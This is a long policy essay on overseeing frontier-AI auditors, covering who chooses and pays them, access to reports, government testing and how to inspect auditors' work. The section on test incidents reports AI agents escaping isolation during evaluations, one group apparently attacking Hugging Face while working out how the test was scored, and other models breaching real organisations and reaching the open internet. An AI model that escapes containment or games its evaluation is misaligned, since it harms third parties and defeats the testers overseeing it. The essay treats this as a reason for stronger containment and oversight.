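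The whole package cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimate the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over time, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney a week later and get roughly the right answer. It can also rerun a standard test on an AI model, so a bonus for accuracy would be feasible for such tests. But whether a developer's safeguards are adequate is a matter of judgement, and paying auditors to agree with a second opinion would mostly reward them for taking the conventional view.

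### Garages and credit rating agencies

In Gujarat the researchers took the choice of auditor away from the client. Where clients keep that choice, inspectors tend to become more lenient as competition among them increases. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests, carried out at 11,423 sites between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price. The fee matters less to them than the customer's repairs, which can be worth more than $2,000 a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

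Each additional rival garage within a fifth of a mile raised the pass rate by just under 0.1 percentage points, after the researchers adjusted for the car's model, age and mileage. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, that is roughly one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. New garages responded most strongly to competition.

Garages don't choose their locations at random, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment. But sites that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments, had no customers to lose and did not become more lenient when there were more test sites nearby. The effect was also larger for cars whose results were easier to manipulate. Each additional rival had a small effect, however, and competition is only part of the problem. Earlier studies of an older type of test estimated that 20 to 50 per cent of cars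 that should have failed passed fraudulently.

A company that issues a bond also usually chooses and pays the credit rating agency that assesses how likely the company is to repay its debts. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2010) found that as Fitch, a third agency, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two established agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default.

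After the 2008 financial crisis, new credit rating agencies began to rate structured products, which are securities built from pools of loans. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* finds that these newcomers gave higher ratings than the established agencies. It also reports "suggestive evidence" that the established agencies became more generous as the newcomers gained market share, even though the crisis had badly damaged their reputations.

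Rosa Abrantes-Metz, an economist, argues that payment by the issuer is probably necessary for "rating shopping" but not enough to cause it, and that adding rating agencies could make it worse. Suppose each auditor independently has a 10 per cent chance of approving a weak safety framework. A developer that can sound out two auditors has a 19 per cent chance of finding one that will approve it. With six auditors, the chance rises to 47 per cent, even though none of them has lowered its standards.

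### The case for competing AI verifiers

Supporters of the proposed FRONTIER Act nevertheless want verifiers to compete. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, wants a competitive market in which verifiers are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Fathom argues that competition would not make verifiers lenient, because the bill would hold them all to one public standard and let the government revoke the licence of any whose work fails in practice. It expects verifiers to win business through cheaper and better methods, since going easy on a client would put their licences at risk.

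This is a reasonable answer, but New York's garages also had a single legal standard and licences that the state could revoke. In 2010 its inspectors made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Pass rates were still higher where garages faced more competition. The state can also find out fairly easily whether a car pollutes too much, whereas the kind of failures the bill addresses are too rare to reveal much about a verifier.

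Supporters could make a better argument from reputation. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged higher prices. They think reputation may work better in a concentrated market, but note that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without oversight. If insurers or large customers insisted on reports from strict verifiers, AI developers would have a reason to pay for strictness, which they lack when they hire a verifier only because the law requires it. Competition to invent better tests would still be useful, but someone other than the developer should choose the verifier.

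### Present rules on fees and funding

In the United States, the developer chooses and pays the auditor under the Illinois Act, California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act bill. The U.S. House of Representatives bill bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

The ban appears in section 4(c) of the bill, on compliance audits. Section 5, on the licensed IVOs that would do the harder job of assessing the largest developers, has no rule on fees. The Under Secretary could fill this gap by regulation, because section 3(c)(1) calls for rules on conflicts of interest. The same provision requires IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue. If the Under Secretary asked IVOs to list their income by client, these reports would show how heavily an IVO relied on one developer.

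Under Section 7, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body headed by the Comptroller General, would report to Congress each year on the IVO market. It would count IVOs, assess their independence, identify barriers to a "competitive and robust" market, and recommend changes in the law. The examples of garages and rating agencies suggest that the GAO could also examine whether IVOs that find fewer problems gain more clients.

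The report to Congress would cover only licensed IVOs, not the unlicensed firms that do compliance audits. The first edition would be due within a year of enactment, about six months after the deadline for the licensing rules, so few IVOs might be licensed by then.

### An auditor with three clients

An invented example shows why income from each client matters. An auditor earns $12 million a year: $6 million from developer A and $3 million each from B and C. Serving a client costs half its fee, and secure facilities and core staff cost another $3 million a year, which leaves a profit of $3 million. If B left, the profit would fall to $1.5 million, and if A left, it would fall to zero.

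Now suppose that a harsh report makes a client 20 percentage points more likely to leave, and that the auditor would lose its licence, and with it the whole profit, if the authority discovered that it had been lenient. Leniency pays whenever

extra chance of losing the client × profit lost with the client > chance of discovery × profit lost with the licence.

For B, the left side is 20 per cent of $1.5 million, or $300,000, so the authority needs a better than 10 per cent chance of discovering leniency. For A, the left side is $600,000, so the authority needs a better than 20 per cent chance. Losing A would cost this auditor as much as losing its licence, so the authority must be more likely to catch a lenient report than A is to punish an honest one.

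The authority could respond by checking the work for A twice as often. It could also limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, but this is difficult in such a small market. The international ethics code for accountants requires safeguards when a listed client provides more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees two years in a row. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under that figure, and there may not be seven developers large enough to need an IVO. A big accounting firm could easily meet the limit, but it would also have more chances to sell a developer other services.

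### Remedies when there are only a few developers

Random assignment addresses the problem most directly, because a developer that cannot choose its auditor cannot reward a lenient one with a contract. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but frontier AI might have three or four, and the authority might have only one or two to draw from after excluding those with conflicts of interest. Random assignment could also send a firm that specialises in cyberattacks to a developer whose main risk is biological.

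An official could instead choose the auditor on merit, though developers would then have a reason to lobby the official. The United States nearly adopted assignment for credit ratings. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to structured products, but the final Dodd-Frank Act replaced the board with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the system.

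Under a pooled levy, every developer pays into a fund that the authority uses to pay the auditors. The law firm Cooley notes that the AI laws in Illinois and New York require large developers to help pay for administering them, so both states could build on that charge. But a levy achieves little if developers still choose their auditors. Drivers in New York could not bargain over the price of a vehicle test, but garages still competed for them by being lenient. The authority would also have to set the audit fee with hardly any comparable audits to guide it, and a fee that was too low would encourage auditors to skimp.

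A fixed term can be a maximum, such as Gujarat's three years or the ten years in the EU's law on online platforms. A maximum term breaks up long relationships between auditors and clients, but an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency because it will soon need another client. Gujarat's limit clearly did not keep auditors honest.

A guaranteed term is more useful. X replaced FTI after an unwelcome audit. A developer could not do that if it needed the authority's consent to dismiss its auditor during a three-year term. But a mediocre auditor would also stay for three years. Longer terms save money because a new auditor spends months learning how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where such costs are high. The term should not be renewable, because an auditor hoping for renewal would have reason to please the client as the term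 neared its end.

Cooling-off periods stop an auditor from selling a developer other services, or its staff from taking jobs there, for some time before and after an audit. They address the temptation garages had to give away a cheap test to win expensive repairs. So few people can test frontier models that a two-year ban on anyone from the industry might leave an AI auditor without enough staff. Applying the ban to one developer at a time would ease the shortage, since someone who had recently left Anthropic could examine OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's. The auditor would then have to keep one company's secrets from reaching its competitor.

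If the state pays for audits out of taxation, the money no longer comes from the developer. The cost would be modest. Six audits at an assumed $4 million each would cost $24 million a year, while a single developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. The greater danger is political, because a legislature can cut the budget in any year, and that risk would discourage firms from entering a market with only one customer. A government may also want a lenient report itself, for example on a model that its armed forces use.

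None of these remedies gives the auditor a reason to work hard. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that rating shopping inflates ratings, but argues that they would not become accurate just because issuers stopped choosing and paying the agencies. An AI auditor with a guaranteed contract and a fixed fee could increase its profit by doing less work. The Gujarat scheme countered this by repeating a fifth of the readings and paying auditors for accuracy.

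For frontier AI, the most practical approach is probably to fund audits through a compulsory levy, have the authority appoint each auditor for a single term of about three years, and regularly repeat part of the auditor's work. The FRONTIER Act would need amending to allow this, since section 5(b) makes the developer "retain" its own IVO. Without an amendment, the Under Secretary might still be able to require official consent before a developer dismisses its IVO, using the power to write conflict-of-interest rules.

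## Giving auditors and the state access without creating new risks

Even an auditor that the developer cannot dismiss will find little if the developer controls what it sees. The auditor needs access to nearly everything, including internal test results, the model itself and staff who can talk freely. The supervising authority needs the auditor's full report and the evidence behind it to judge the auditor's work. The public needs less detail, but enough to tell whether the auditor and the authority are doing their jobs.

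Giving access to auditors also carries different risks from giving it to the state. An auditor may leak a company's secrets or lose control of a model during a test. A government office that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for spies, and a careless public report could help an attacker.

### Who sees the auditor's report

Illinois gives auditors much more access than it gives the state. Auditors can see all the materials they need, subject to the developer's security and confidentiality rules, but the developer redacts the auditors' report before sending it to the state. DLA Piper notes that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the full version, so officials may see no more than the public does.

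The developer may remove from the audit report whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. If an auditor finds that a developer skipped a test its safety framework requires, the developer could delete the passage because it would show attackers a weakness. That might be a fair reason to keep it from the public, but the Attorney General would not see it either. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and five years afterwards, so the state might obtain a copy through a lawsuit. But the state would first need grounds to sue, and the deleted passage may be the only evidence of them.

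The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, does better for the very large developers that must retain an IVO. Under section 5(e), a developer that denies the IVO unredacted access faces a daily penalty, and any security rules it imposes on the IVO must be narrowly tailored. The IVO must also report any material limit on what it could examine, so readers can tell a clean result from an incomplete examination.

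Section 5(n) entitles the Under Secretary and the federal Attorney General to see the unredacted report and its supporting materials on request. Under section 5(j), the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Section 5(m) allows only redactions reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and privacy.

If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general considers a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the full report privately to do so. The bill doesn't specify what happens next, but a developer that redacted too much would breach section 5(j) and could face the daily penalty. Journalists and researchers have no right to request a review, so an excessive redaction would stand if none of the officials above objected.

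The state's own right of access, in section 5(n), is missing from section 5(p)'s list of provisions whose breach brings a daily penalty. If a developer refused to hand over supporting materials, the Attorney General could seek an injunction but not a fine. The omission may be a drafting mistake, because the list does include section 5(k), which places no duty on developers.

The bill is less clear about access to the compliance audits that all large developers would need. Section 4(c)(5) gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access only to a redacted report, but section 4(f) requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The Under Secretary would therefore probably get the full report, while the Attorney General, who would have to take the developer to court, would not. Neither official has a right to the auditor's working papers.

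| | Illinois annual audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | All necessary materials | All reasonably necessary information, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking | All reasonably necessary information, under narrowly tailored security rules |
| Government | Redacted report | Probably the full report, for the Under Secretary only | Full report, with supporting materials on request |
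| Public | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report |
| Check on redactions | Developer must describe and justify them | Developer must describe and justify them | Same, plus review by the Under Secretary |

### Freedom of information

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records unless an exemption applies. Section 5(r) of the FRONTIER Act would exempt all IVO reports, summaries and supporting materials that reach the Under Secretary. A decent argument for this is that developers will be slower to hand over documents if they fear that a competitor could then request them.

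Existing disclosure exemptions already cover trade secrets, confidential commercial information and classified material. An agency that relies on one of them must justify doing so, in court if necessary. Under the blanket exemption in Section 5(r), it would not have to show that disclosure would do any harm. Section 5(r) also has no time limit, so a report on a model that its developer retired ten years ago would still be exempt. An exemption that expired after, say, five years would protect current secrets and let researchers check old audits against what happened later.

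The clause in section 5(r) may not work as drafted. The Freedom of Information Act exempts records that other statutes keep secret, but a statute enacted since 2009 must cite the paragraph containing that exemption to rely on it, and section 5(r) does not. The clause also applies only to IVO assessments, so the ordinary exemptions would still govern requests for compliance audits.

### Reading the papers or testing the model

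The FRONTIER Act does not let the Under Secretary enter a developer's premises, summon witnesses or test a model, so the Under Secretary would depend on what developers, auditors and any informants chose to report. Section 5(h) allows the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident, but only for very large developers, and an IVO would carry it out. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can evaluate a model itself.

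The bill would cause trouble in an emergency because it gives the Secretary of Commerce no right to use a model for a technical assessment. The Secretary must prepare that assessment before making the finding needed for a final order restricting the model, if the department has published relevant methods. If the developer requested a hearing, the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the provisional order. That evidence would have to come from the IVO or a cooperating developer.

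The US government currently relies on developers' cooperation to test their models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had all agreed to give CAISI access to models before release. These agreements are voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could withdraw.

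The PIP breast implant case showed how little an inspector learns from documents a company has prepared for inspection. Congress could require developers to let the Under Secretary, or an expert the Under Secretary appoints, test a model directly, and penalise those that refuse. A power to enter premises would need more careful drafting, because the Supreme Court held in 1978 that federal workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry.

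### The halt to CAISI's publications

A government that tests models itself can still undermine supervision by keeping the results secret. In a letter of 26 June, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He argued that published results help other researchers, and pointed to CAISI's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He accepted that the National Security Agency should have a role, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible.

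Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the letter's two recipients. He was also among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. The halt was to last while agencies carried out President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Under the order, the head of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing.

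The White House has not publicly explained its decision. When the Journal asked, a spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, replying that "the entire administration is working closely together". Budd's letter seems to have received no public reply. On 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the halt by 1 September. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* still described the centre as no longer publishing its research, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could then alter or tone down the centre's findings.

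Despite the halt, in July the centre and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The website of the centre, now called CAISSI, also still lists as news an assessment by CAISI (2026) of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai. Publishing reports on Chinese models while withholding those on American ones would mislead readers about their relative safety. Khanna cites reports that even the assessments of Chinese models no longer cover censorship and propaganda.

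CAISI continued testing in private, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but no law requires developers or the rest of government to act on the results. Publishing results is therefore one of the few ways such a body can influence anyone. The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their recent models list several vulnerabilities it found and none found by CAISI.

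Secrecy would also make auditors harder to supervise. An IVO might report that a model could not help with a serious cyberattack when CAISI had found the opposite. If CAISI had published its result, the IVO would have to explain the difference. If the result were secret, only a few officials could notice the conflict, and they may prefer not to embarrass a company the government favours. Without published results, the public also can't tell whether a model passed, failed or was never tested. The testing standard can be secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

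Some results need to stay secret, especially details that would help someone repeat an attack. A legislature could still require the tester to publish, for every model, the date of the test, the kinds of risk it covered and the overall conclusion. If the developer had a flaw to fix, publication could wait for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days. An official who wanted a longer delay would have to give the legislature a written reason.

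### When testing causes the harm

Testers check whether a model is dangerous by asking it to do dangerous things, sometimes with its safeguards off. In several cases in 2026, models under test reached real systems outside the test.

The largest incident began on 11 July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. The leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, one from each party, asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026).

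On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August and reached the open internet while a third party was testing its performance.

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own models, and had large security teams and detailed knowledge of how the models worked. An independent auditor would probably have a smaller security team and know less about the models. A regime that requires more outside testing should therefore license testers partly on whether they can test safely, and hold government testers to the same rules.

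**Containment.** The FRONTIER Act does not require applicants for an IVO licence to plan how they would keep a model contained. The Under Secretary could require this through the minimum requirements for assessments. The rules could require IVOs to cut off outside networks by default, have a second team check the settings before each run, and keep someone on duty who can stop the test. The authority should also inspect the test environment itself, since both OpenAI and Anthropic were wrong about how well they had isolated theirs. A sealed copy of a network is expensive to build and less realistic than the internet, so a test may miss some of what a model can do. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the alternative is to risk attacking somebody else's computers.

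The bill also limits what developers can demand of testers. A developer may impose security rules on a compliance auditor to protect cybersecurity, national security or public safety. For an IVO, which is more likely to run hazardous tests, the bill mentions only trade secrets and confidential business information as grounds for such rules. A developer that insisted on stricter containment might have to justify it as protecting its secrets.

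The FRONTIER Act requires only developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Loss of control of a model counts as such an incident, so an escape during a test probably would too. But if a model escaped while an IVO was testing it, the IVO would have to alert the government only if the escape posed an imminent catastrophic risk or changed the IVO's earlier findings. The bill should give testers the same 72-hour duty and require them to tell the victim, which it currently requires of no one.

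A deadline that starts when the tester learns of an incident is also of little use if nobody is monitoring the tests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Testers should therefore have to monitor outgoing traffic and keep logs that the supervising authority can inspect.

**Security vetting.** A tester with access to a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it works, could steal them or let somebody else do so. The FRONTIER Act does not require background checks on testers, but the state should vet those who do the most sensitive work. Vetting would give the government some control over whom an auditor may employ, and the government might refuse people because they had worked for a company it disliked. Testers should therefore be able to appeal to someone outside the office that vets them.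 Testing on the developer's premises would reduce the risk of theft, but it would let the developer watch the tests and prepare its next model for them.

The bill does not require IVOs to carry insurance. Without it, an auditor that makes a profit of $3 million a year could not pay for $20 million of damage that one of its tests did to a hospital's computers. The bill's immunity clause could also leave the victims of the worst accidents with nothing. It covers losses from catastrophic risks, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The hospital could sue over its $20 million loss, but if the damage came to $2 billion, the IVO could claim immunity. A court might reject the claim because the definition refers to the developer's use of a model and not the auditor's, but the victims would have to litigate the point first.

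An insurer would have its own reason to check a tester's containment before covering the tester. But because there have been so few incidents on which to base prices, insurers may charge more than a small auditor can afford, or exclude escapes from coverage. American nuclear operators carry private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents through an industry pool. Developers could fund a similar pool for test accidents through the levy that pays for their audits.

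## Checking whether the auditors' work is sound

A careless auditor's report can look much like a careful one's, even when both auditors had full access. The supervising authority therefore has to check the work behind the report. The six main ways to do this range in effort from a day's reading to stationing staff permanently at the developer's offices.

### From reading reports to working on site

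An official who reads a report can see whether the auditor covered everything the law requires, whether it disclosed limits on its access and whether its conclusions fit the evidence it cites. Comparing several reports may also show that one auditor never finds problems, or reuses the same paragraphs for different clients. But a complete and consistent report can still be false. If an auditor writes that it tested a safeguard 500 times, an official can't tell from the report whether it did.

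The audit file contains the test logs, interview notes and drafts, so an inspector can trace each conclusion back to its evidence. If the auditor reported 500 tests and the logs show only 60, the inspector has found a serious fault. An inspector can't learn from the file what the developer hid from the auditor, and an auditor that expects an inspection can tidy the file beforehand. American auditing standards therefore require accountants to close the file soon after they sign the report, and to date and explain anything they add later. The FRONTIER Act bill would make IVOs keep their supporting materials for five years, but has no rule on when they must create them. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the work.

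Interviews reveal things nobody wrote down. A junior tester might mention that a manager cut a test from three weeks to four days, or that the firm softened the wording of a finding after the developer saw a draft. Inspectors should interview staff one at a time and include people who have left the firm. Staff may forget, rehearse their answers or fear for their jobs, so interviews are most useful for deciding which files to check next.

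A back-check repeats part of the auditor's work, as the engineering colleges did with a fifth of the readings in the Gujarat experiment. It is the cheapest way to test whether a result was true, since inspecting the auditor's files mainly tests whether the auditor had grounds for it. However, it only works on results that the auditor reported, so it can't cover a test the auditor never ran, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

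To find gaps like that, the authority can have a second team repeat the whole assessment without seeing the first team's report. This could take months at a frontier developer, so an authority could do it only occasionally. The two teams will also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with poor work, and someone has to work out which disagreements matter.

The most expensive option is a resident inspector. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear power plant and normally reassigns them after seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. A resident inspector sees what happens between audits, including whether managers become less careful once the auditor has left.

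Even so, a resident inspector can see signs of a serious problem without recognizing it. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a liner less than half an inch thick still held in the coolant. The GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in 2004 that the resident inspectors had known about acid deposits on the lid and clogged air monitors but had not found them alarming.

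A resident inspector at an AI developer would mostly watch the developer, but could also see how long the auditors stayed and whom they talked to. Unlike the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, the inspector would work for the state, and the company could not end the arrangement.

### How many results to check

An authority that chooses back-checking has to decide how many results to repeat. Suppose that 10 per cent of an auditor's findings are false, and that a repeat always exposes a false one. A single check of a randomly chosen finding then has a 90 per cent chance of turning up nothing. If the checks are independent of each other, the chance that 22 of them all turn up nothing is 0.9²², or about 10 per cent, so

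chance of catching at least one false finding = 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90 per cent.

The number of checks needed rises quickly as false findings become rarer. For the same 90 per cent chance of catching at least one, the authority would need 45 checks if 5 per cent of findings were false and 230 if only 1 per cent were. It needs fewer when the report is short, because each finding that proves sound noticeably raises the share of false ones among those left. If a report contains 40 findings and four are false, 17 checks are enough.

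Many of an auditor's findings could also be false even if a small number of checks reveal no errors. If 22 checks find nothing wrong, the authority can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 13 per cent of findings are false.

The checks must also be independent, but often they won't be. If one tester invented results, all the false findings may be in that tester's part of the report, and 22 checks drawn from other parts would miss them. The authority should therefore sample from every tester and every type of risk, and keep the selection secret until the auditor can no longer change the file.

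### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

In 2002, Congress set up the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 such companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. Inspectors choose most of the audits because they look risky, and choose some at random. They usually examine the parts of an audit where mistakes are most likely, read the working papers and question the people who did the work.

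Part I.A of the PCAOB's public report on an audit firm lists the most serious findings, which are cases where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB can make such a finding even if the company's accounts were correct, so it can criticise poor work without waiting for a scandal. This approach would suit AI, where disasters are too rare to show which auditors are careless.

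According to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026), inspectors examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms in 2025. The share of those audits with a Part I.A finding fell for nearly every type of firm.

| Type of firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Four largest US firms (the Big Four) | 20% | 8% |
| Independent US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
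| Independent US firms inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Independent non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Inspectors deliberately choose audits that are likely to have problems, so these rates do not describe audits in general. The auditors of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB inspects under a separate programme, do much worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent the year before.

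Research suggests that inspection improves audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whose auditors worked in countries that barred PCAOB inspectors. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than those it could not. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began, so existing differences between the countries are a less likely explanation. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) found that audit firms criticised by inspectors for their audits of internal controls became more likely to report control problems at clients whose accounts turned out to be wrong.

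Both studies measure audit quality indirectly, and a warning may reflect an auditor's excessive caution rather than honesty. They still give better evidence than the deficiency rates, which depend on the inspectors' choices and judgement.

### The KPMG leak

Inspection only works if the auditor can't prepare for it. In the mid-2010s, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) was finding serious deficiencies in about half of the KPMG audits it inspected, and KPMG's leaders were under pressure to improve the results. The firm hired a PCAOB employee, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential inspection plans with him. Others at the PCAOB later leaked lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine.

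KPMG partners used the lists to have staff recheck the chosen audits before the inspectors arrived. The firm reported the leak in early 2017 after one of its partners raised it internally. Federal prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to settle with the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB. The settlement covered both the leak and cheating by KPMG staff on internal training exams.

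Something similar could happen in AI because the same few people could work for developers, auditors and the government in turn. An authority can limit the damage by drawing its sample at the last moment and telling very few people about it. It could also take a sealed copy of every audit file on the day the auditor signs the report, so that later changes are easy to see.

### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

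The Big Four's combined deficiency rate was 12 per cent in 2020 and 16 per cent in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It rose to 26 per cent for the next two years, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025, the lowest rate of the six years. EY's rate fell from 37 per cent to 5 per cent in two years.

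CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions whether audits improved as much as the Big Four's inspection results suggest. It puts the odds that chance alone explains the 2025 improvement at 1 in 14,000. It also notes that the four firms' reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, although all four had the same date the year before. A firm has 30 days to contest a draft report with the PCAOB, and can then ask the SEC to review the findings. Both steps are private, so the PCAOB or the SEC could have removed findings without the public knowing. The post acknowledges that its explanation is speculative.

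The other evidence is mixed. Small American firms also improved sharply, and they have far less political influence than the Big Four. But *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) reports rates of 34 per cent at BDO and 33 per cent at Grant Thornton, the next two firms in size. Canada's audit regulator, CPAB (2026), found serious faults in 23 per cent of the files it inspected in 2025, down from 24 per cent the year before. If new technology had transformed auditing in a single year, Canadian firms would probably have improved more. The comparison is loose, though, because CPAB inspected only 120 files.

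The odds of 1 in 14,000 make luck a very unlikely explanation, but they don't show whether the audits were better, the inspectors were more lenient, or the selected files were easier. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said in October that the board was still working to identify the causes. The board could resolve much of the doubt by having outside experts re-inspect a random sample of the files under the 2023 standards.

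The doubts arise partly because the board has lost much of its independence. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC, which has been able to dismiss board members at will since the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling, then replaced all but one of them. Logothetis had spent forty years at EY before he retired in 2019, according to the SEC (2026). The board's budget and staff have shrunk too. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 audit cases that the board completed in 2025 before the previous chair left in July, and five that it completed in the rest of the year.

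Logothetis also wants to change how inspectors choose files. In April he told an advisory group that inspectors should use each firm's internal assessments to find risky clients (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program*, 2026). Interviewed for CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board’s credibility problem*, he compared the board to the FAA, the aviation regulator whose job is to prevent crashes, and said the board might look at more files than before.

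Letting firms' self-assessments guide inspections has some merit, because a firm knows its own weak spots better than any inspector. But a firm that chose to hide a weak spot could then steer inspectors away from it. *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026) reports that in June the PCAOB also proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. Without that expert, inspectors would have less reason to trust the self-assessments. An AI authority could use auditors' self-assessments to choose part of its inspection sample, but it should choose the rest at random, which would also let it compare one year with the next.

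### Repeating inspections of hospitals

The PCAOB mostly checks whether the auditor had enough evidence. The US government goes further with hospitals by sending a second team to repeat the inspection. A hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, will pay it. Most hospitals prove that they meet these conditions by paying a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, to inspect them.

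The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, then has state inspectors re-survey a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days. If they find a serious breach that the accreditor missed, CMS counts this as a disparity. It reports the disparity rate to Congress every year.

The GAO examined 500 of these repeat surveys from fiscal years 2000 to 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 of the hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed the problems in 123 of them. In the mid-2010s, CMS was still reporting hospital disparity rates of around 40 per cent.

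In the GAO's sample of 500 hospitals, the Joint Commission failed to identify 123 of the 157 with serious deficiencies, or 78 per cent. CMS's measure divides the 123 by all 500 hospitals, so the disparity rate would be 25 per cent. An accreditor can therefore score well on CMS's measure simply because most of its clients are good. If only 5 per cent of hospitals had serious faults, an accreditor that missed every one of them would have a disparity rate of 5 per cent. An AI authority should publish both figures.

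Not every disparity was the accreditor's fault. Equipment can break and staff can leave within 60 days. Most of the deficiencies in the GAO's sample concerned buildings and fire safety, which accreditors and state inspectors may examine differently. The deficiencies made up only about 2 per cent of the roughly 11,000 conditions the state inspectors checked. Still, it is hard to believe that so many hospitals developed serious problems just after the Joint Commission left.

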